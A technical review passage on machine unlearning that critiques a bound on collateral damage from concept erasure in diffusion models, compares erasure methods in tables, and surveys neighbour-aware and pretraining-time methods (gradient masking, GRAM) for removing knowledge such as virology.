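Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues (2026), in *You Can't Have It Both Ways*, argue that overlap sets a minimum on the damage from deleting a concept completely, whatever the method. They study diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step. Cross-attention layers let a text prompt guide this process. For each prompt, they record the output of one such layer halfway through the process and average it over the picture to get a single activation vector. A concept's region is the set of vectors from prompts that produce a picture of it.

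Their bound is

γ ≥ κ(1 − ε) / L.

- κ is the share of the target concept's region that the regions of other concepts also cover. Each region includes a margin around its vectors.
- ε is the highest probability, over all prompts, that the edited model still draws the target.
- L limits how sharply the pictures respond to the activations. If an activation moves a distance d, the probability that a concept appears changes by at most L × d.
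- γ is the average distance that activations move on prompts for other concepts.

The argument has four steps:

1. Before deletion, a prompt in the target's region produces the target with a probability of 1. Afterwards, the probability is at most ε.
2. The probability has fallen by at least 1 − ε, so the activation must have moved by at least (1 − ε)/L.
3. Other concepts share a fraction κ of the region, so their prompts in the shared part must move at least as far.
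4. Averaging over the prompts for other concepts gives the bound.

Wang and colleagues estimate κ at 0.81 for horses and L at about 0.174 for the layer they measured. If ε is 0.05, horse activations have to move by at least 5.5, and the lower bound on γ is 4.4. For castles, with a κ of 0.27, the lower bound is 1.5. Whenever κ is above zero, no method covered by the theorem can make both ε and γ zero.

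### Could later layers separate what one layer mixes?

The bound applies to the movement of activations inside the network, not to the quality of the pictures. An activation can move in a direction that has no effect on later layers, and L gives only an upper limit on their response. So even if the bound holds, a model that has unlearned horses could still draw donkeys as well as before.

The most important assumption is that erasure must move every activation in the target's region by some minimum distance. Wang's team checked this on six methods for erasing horses, and all six moved the horse activations, by averages of roughly 6 to 16. One of them, TRUST, which fine-tunes only the neurons most associated with the target, moved activations by 15.8 for horses, 8.8 for related animals and 3.1 for unrelated concepts. These measurements don't show that every possible method must move the target's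 activations.

A method that acts only after the measured layer need not change that layer's activations. For example, a filter could inspect each finished picture and replace any that contains a horse. The probability of a horse appearing could then drop from 1 to 0 without any movement at the measured layer, which no finite L allows. Wang's team treat L as a property of the whole network, so it also absorbs changes elsewhere, but this doesn't help when the measured movement is zero. They also estimate L by comparing different prompts in the original model, whereas the proof compares the original and edited models on the same prompt.

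The filter only suppresses output, but edits inside the network could also use later layers. The original model can separate horses from donkeys, since it draws the right animal for each prompt even though other concepts cover 81% of the horse region. The estimate counts a horse vector as shared if some neighbour's vector is about as close to it as a typical second horse vector would be, so shared vectors can still differ. The estimate also averages over the picture, which discards details that later layers still receive. A deletion method could in principle use these differences.

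Step 3 also has a gap, because κ is a share of the target's region, while γ is an average over prompts for all other concepts. Suppose that 5 of 64 other concepts overlap with horses, and that half of their prompts fall in the shared part. Those prompts could cover 81% of the horse region but make up only 4% of the prompts in the average. The full proof also assumes that the share of prompts is at least as large as the share of the region. This is more plausible if the average includes only close neighbours, which the experiments mainly measure.

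### Thirteen methods compared

Wang's team tested thirteen deletion methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using dogs, bears, horses, cats and castles as targets. An automatic classifier identified what each picture showed. Some prompts named the target, while others only hinted at it, such as "a jockey at the racetrack" for a horse. The table shows percentages for seven versions of the model, averaged over the five targets. Neighbour preservation is the classifier's accuracy on pictures of related concepts, relative to the original model.

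| Method | Target absent when named | Target appears after a hint | Neighbours preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 58.7 | 100 |
| UCE | 80.6 | 10.5 | 88.6 |
| SEOT | 82.6 | 24.5 | 85.1 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 9.0 | 71.5 |
| SLD | 99.6 | 0.5 | 58.8 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 3.0 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 3.5 | 18.0 |

UCE and RECE calculate a direct change to the cross-attention weights. SEOT and SLD leave the weights unchanged and intervene during image generation. AdvUnlearn and STEREO fine-tune the model to resist prompts designed to bring the target back.

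None of the thirteen methods removed the named target more than 90% of the time while preserving over 80% on neighbours. TRUST came closest, removing it 94.2% of the time and preserving 76.4%. STEREO nearly eliminated the target but preserved only 18% of the neighbours' accuracy. SEOT preserved 85%, but the target still appeared after about a quarter of the hints.

The comparison shows a trade-off among existing methods, but it doesn't show that any of them has reached a limit. SLD and RECE erased the target about as thoroughly as STEREO and preserved three times as much on neighbours, so most of STEREO's damage was avoidable. These are averages, and results varied widely between targets. The standard deviation of UCE's neighbour preservation, for example, was 25 points.

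STEREO provides the clearest test of whether damage rises with overlap, because it erased every target almost completely. The table gives the overlap at two layers, since Wang's team estimated κ mainly in a middle layer but measured how much neighbours' activations moved in a later one.

| Target | Overlap, middle layer | Neighbours preserved (%) | Movement of neighbours, later layer | Overlap, later layer |
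|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 0.27 | 32.0 | 75.9 | 0.39 |
| Cat | 0.77 | 27.6 | 234.2 | 0.36 |
| Horse | 0.81 | 14.7 | 233.4 | 0.61 |
| Bear | 0.82 | 13.8 | 240.9 | 0.91 |
| Dog | 0.89 | 1.8 | 257.0 | 0.76 |

Preservation falls steadily as the middle-layer overlap rises, and movement is almost proportional to that overlap. Wang's team treat this proportionality as a direct test of the bound, but the bound requires overlap and movement to be measured in the same layer. In the later layer, castles and cats had nearly the same overlap, yet the neighbours of cats moved three times as far as those of castles.

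Overlap also explains little of the damage around castles. The neighbours of castles lost 68% of their accuracy at an overlap of 0.27, while those of cats lost 72% at almost three times the overlap. In a further test with four methods and five new targets, average preservation fell as overlap rose, as the theory predicts, but only from 65.0% for snakes (overlap 0.37) to 58.8% for cars (overlap 0.83).

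### Why the bound does not transfer to language models

The bound depends on features of these image models that language models lack. A classifier can detect a horse in a picture, but knowledge of virology can appear in an explanation, a calculation or a choice between answers, so the probability that it is "present" needs a new definition. The regions come from a layer that specifically adds the prompt's information to the image, whereas a language model processes the prompt and answer in the same layers.

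The image model FLUX lacks a suitable layer for measuring overlap because it processes text and picture together. A substitute measure came out near 1 even for unrelated concepts, so Wang's team could not test the relationship between overlap and damage. Damage still fell mostly on related concepts. After deletion by fine-tuning, preservation was 36% to 41% for related concepts and more than 95% for unrelated ones.

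Differences between backward signals can keep gradients separate even when activations overlap, so a version for language models would also have to show that no edit could use those differences. Existing evidence from language models doesn't establish a minimum amount of damage. *GONE* (2026) reports that, after deletion, answer probability differs by about 10% between the retained facts most similar to the forget set and those least similar. Its theory gives only an upper bound on the drift.

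### Training on the neighbours

One response to the claim that damage is unavoidable is to give the deletion method the neighbours explicitly, as *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* does for classifiers. The first of its two stages raises the loss on the forget set, while an automatically adjusted penalty keeps the loss on distant retained examples near its original value. This stage ignores close neighbours, whose gradients would conflict with the deletion.

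The second stage trains on those neighbours. It removes the components of each step that lie along the gradients of the forget loss and the loss on distant retained data, so that the repair does not undo the deletion. Projection usually serves the reverse purpose of protecting retained knowledge from deletion.

Protecting the average forget loss was too weak. Two forgotten examples with losses of 5 and 5 have the same average as two with losses of 0.1 and 9.9, but in the second case the model recognizes the example with a loss of 0.1 again. The method therefore sorts the forget losses from lowest to highest and penalizes changes in the sorted list. The table shows percent accuracy on unseen test examples.

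| Deleted group | Close neighbours | Deleted, before and after | Neighbours, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aquarium fish | Other fish | 90.0 → 2.3 | 80.0 → 78.2 |
| Dogs | Other mammals | 89.4 → 3.1 | 95.0 → 91.3 |
| Toxic sentences about LGBTQ people, mislabelled as normal | Non-toxic sentences about them | 78.1 → 14.3 | 95.5 → 85.9 |
| Unsmiling women who are not young and wear no glasses | Other unsmiling women | 81.4 → 25.5 | 89.9 → 75.1 |

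In the first test, the classifier had to stop labelling aquarium fish as "fish" while still labelling other fish that way. DELETE, a competing method, made the classifier forget aquarium fish completely but left its accuracy on other fish at 2.8%. A developer who can supply examples of similar things the classifier should still recognise can therefore avoid much of the damage that ordinary methods cause.

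Some trade-off remained. Removing the penalty on the sorted losses raised accuracy on the other fish from 78.2% to 87.0%, but it also raised accuracy on aquarium fish from 2.3% to 14.3%. In the last two tests, neighbours lost 10 to 15 points and forgetting was less complete. The goal in these tests also isn't to match a retrained model. A model retrained without aquarium fish would probably still recognize many of them as fish, so driving accuracy on them towards zero creates a conflict that matching the retrained model would not.

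Language-model methods use neighbours in simpler ways. *What Should LLMs Forget* describes one that samples retained examples more often the closer they are to the forget set, and *GONE* adds a term that restricts changes to neighbouring facts. Both methods need the retained data to include the vulnerable neighbours.

### Separating knowledge during training

The other approach is to prevent the entanglement. Selective gradient masking was designed to do this, and the developer sets the biology parameters to zero after training. Shilov and colleagues tested it on Wikipedia with models the same size as those in the graded experiment. They compared it with a weak data filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science.

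At any given loss on the adjacent subjects, masking left less knowledge of biology than either filter. It also made the deletion hard to reverse. Restoring the original performance took further training on about 92 million tokens (words or word fragments) of biology text, the same as with strict filtering, compared with 13 million after RMU. But masking also lowered the model's general performance to that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation.

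The weak filter results also show that a correct deletion includes some loss on the adjacent subjects. The model trained on the weakly filtered data is the retraining reference here, to the extent that the article labels are accurate, and it predicted text on those subjects worse than a model trained on everything. The unfiltered model had evidently learned something useful about medicine, chemistry or earth science from the biology articles.

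Incorrect labels matter less with masking than with filtering, because of absorption. Shilov's team trained a smaller model on English and Spanish stories and left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled. After deletion, the model performed as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about one million Spanish tokens.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module to each layer for every sensitive subject. Training on text about a subject always updates that subject's modules but only sometimes updates the shared parameters. Removing the modules then removes most of what the model learned about the subject, except what it learned from general text.

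The GRAM experiments covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. A model's score was the fraction of training an ordinary model needed to reach the same loss, so a lower score on deleted subjects meant better removal. With half the labels missing, GRAM scored 0.60 on those subjects and data filtering scored 0.85. With full labels, GRAM performed about as well as filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

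Both methods require the developer to choose the knowledge before training, so the developer can't use them to meet a later request to erase someone's data from an existing model. Roland and colleagues describe their work as preliminary and say that Anthropic, which collaborated on it, has not applied it to its production models.

They also caution that it may be impossible for any method to cleanly separate wanted from unwanted capabilities when the two overlap substantially. Their tests provide little evidence about that case, because the four subjects are far apart. Separating virology from cybersecurity is much easier than separating dangerous virology from the knowledge needed to make vaccines. The Wikipedia test of separating biology from medicine is closer to that case, but it used a small model and measured only how well the model predicted text.
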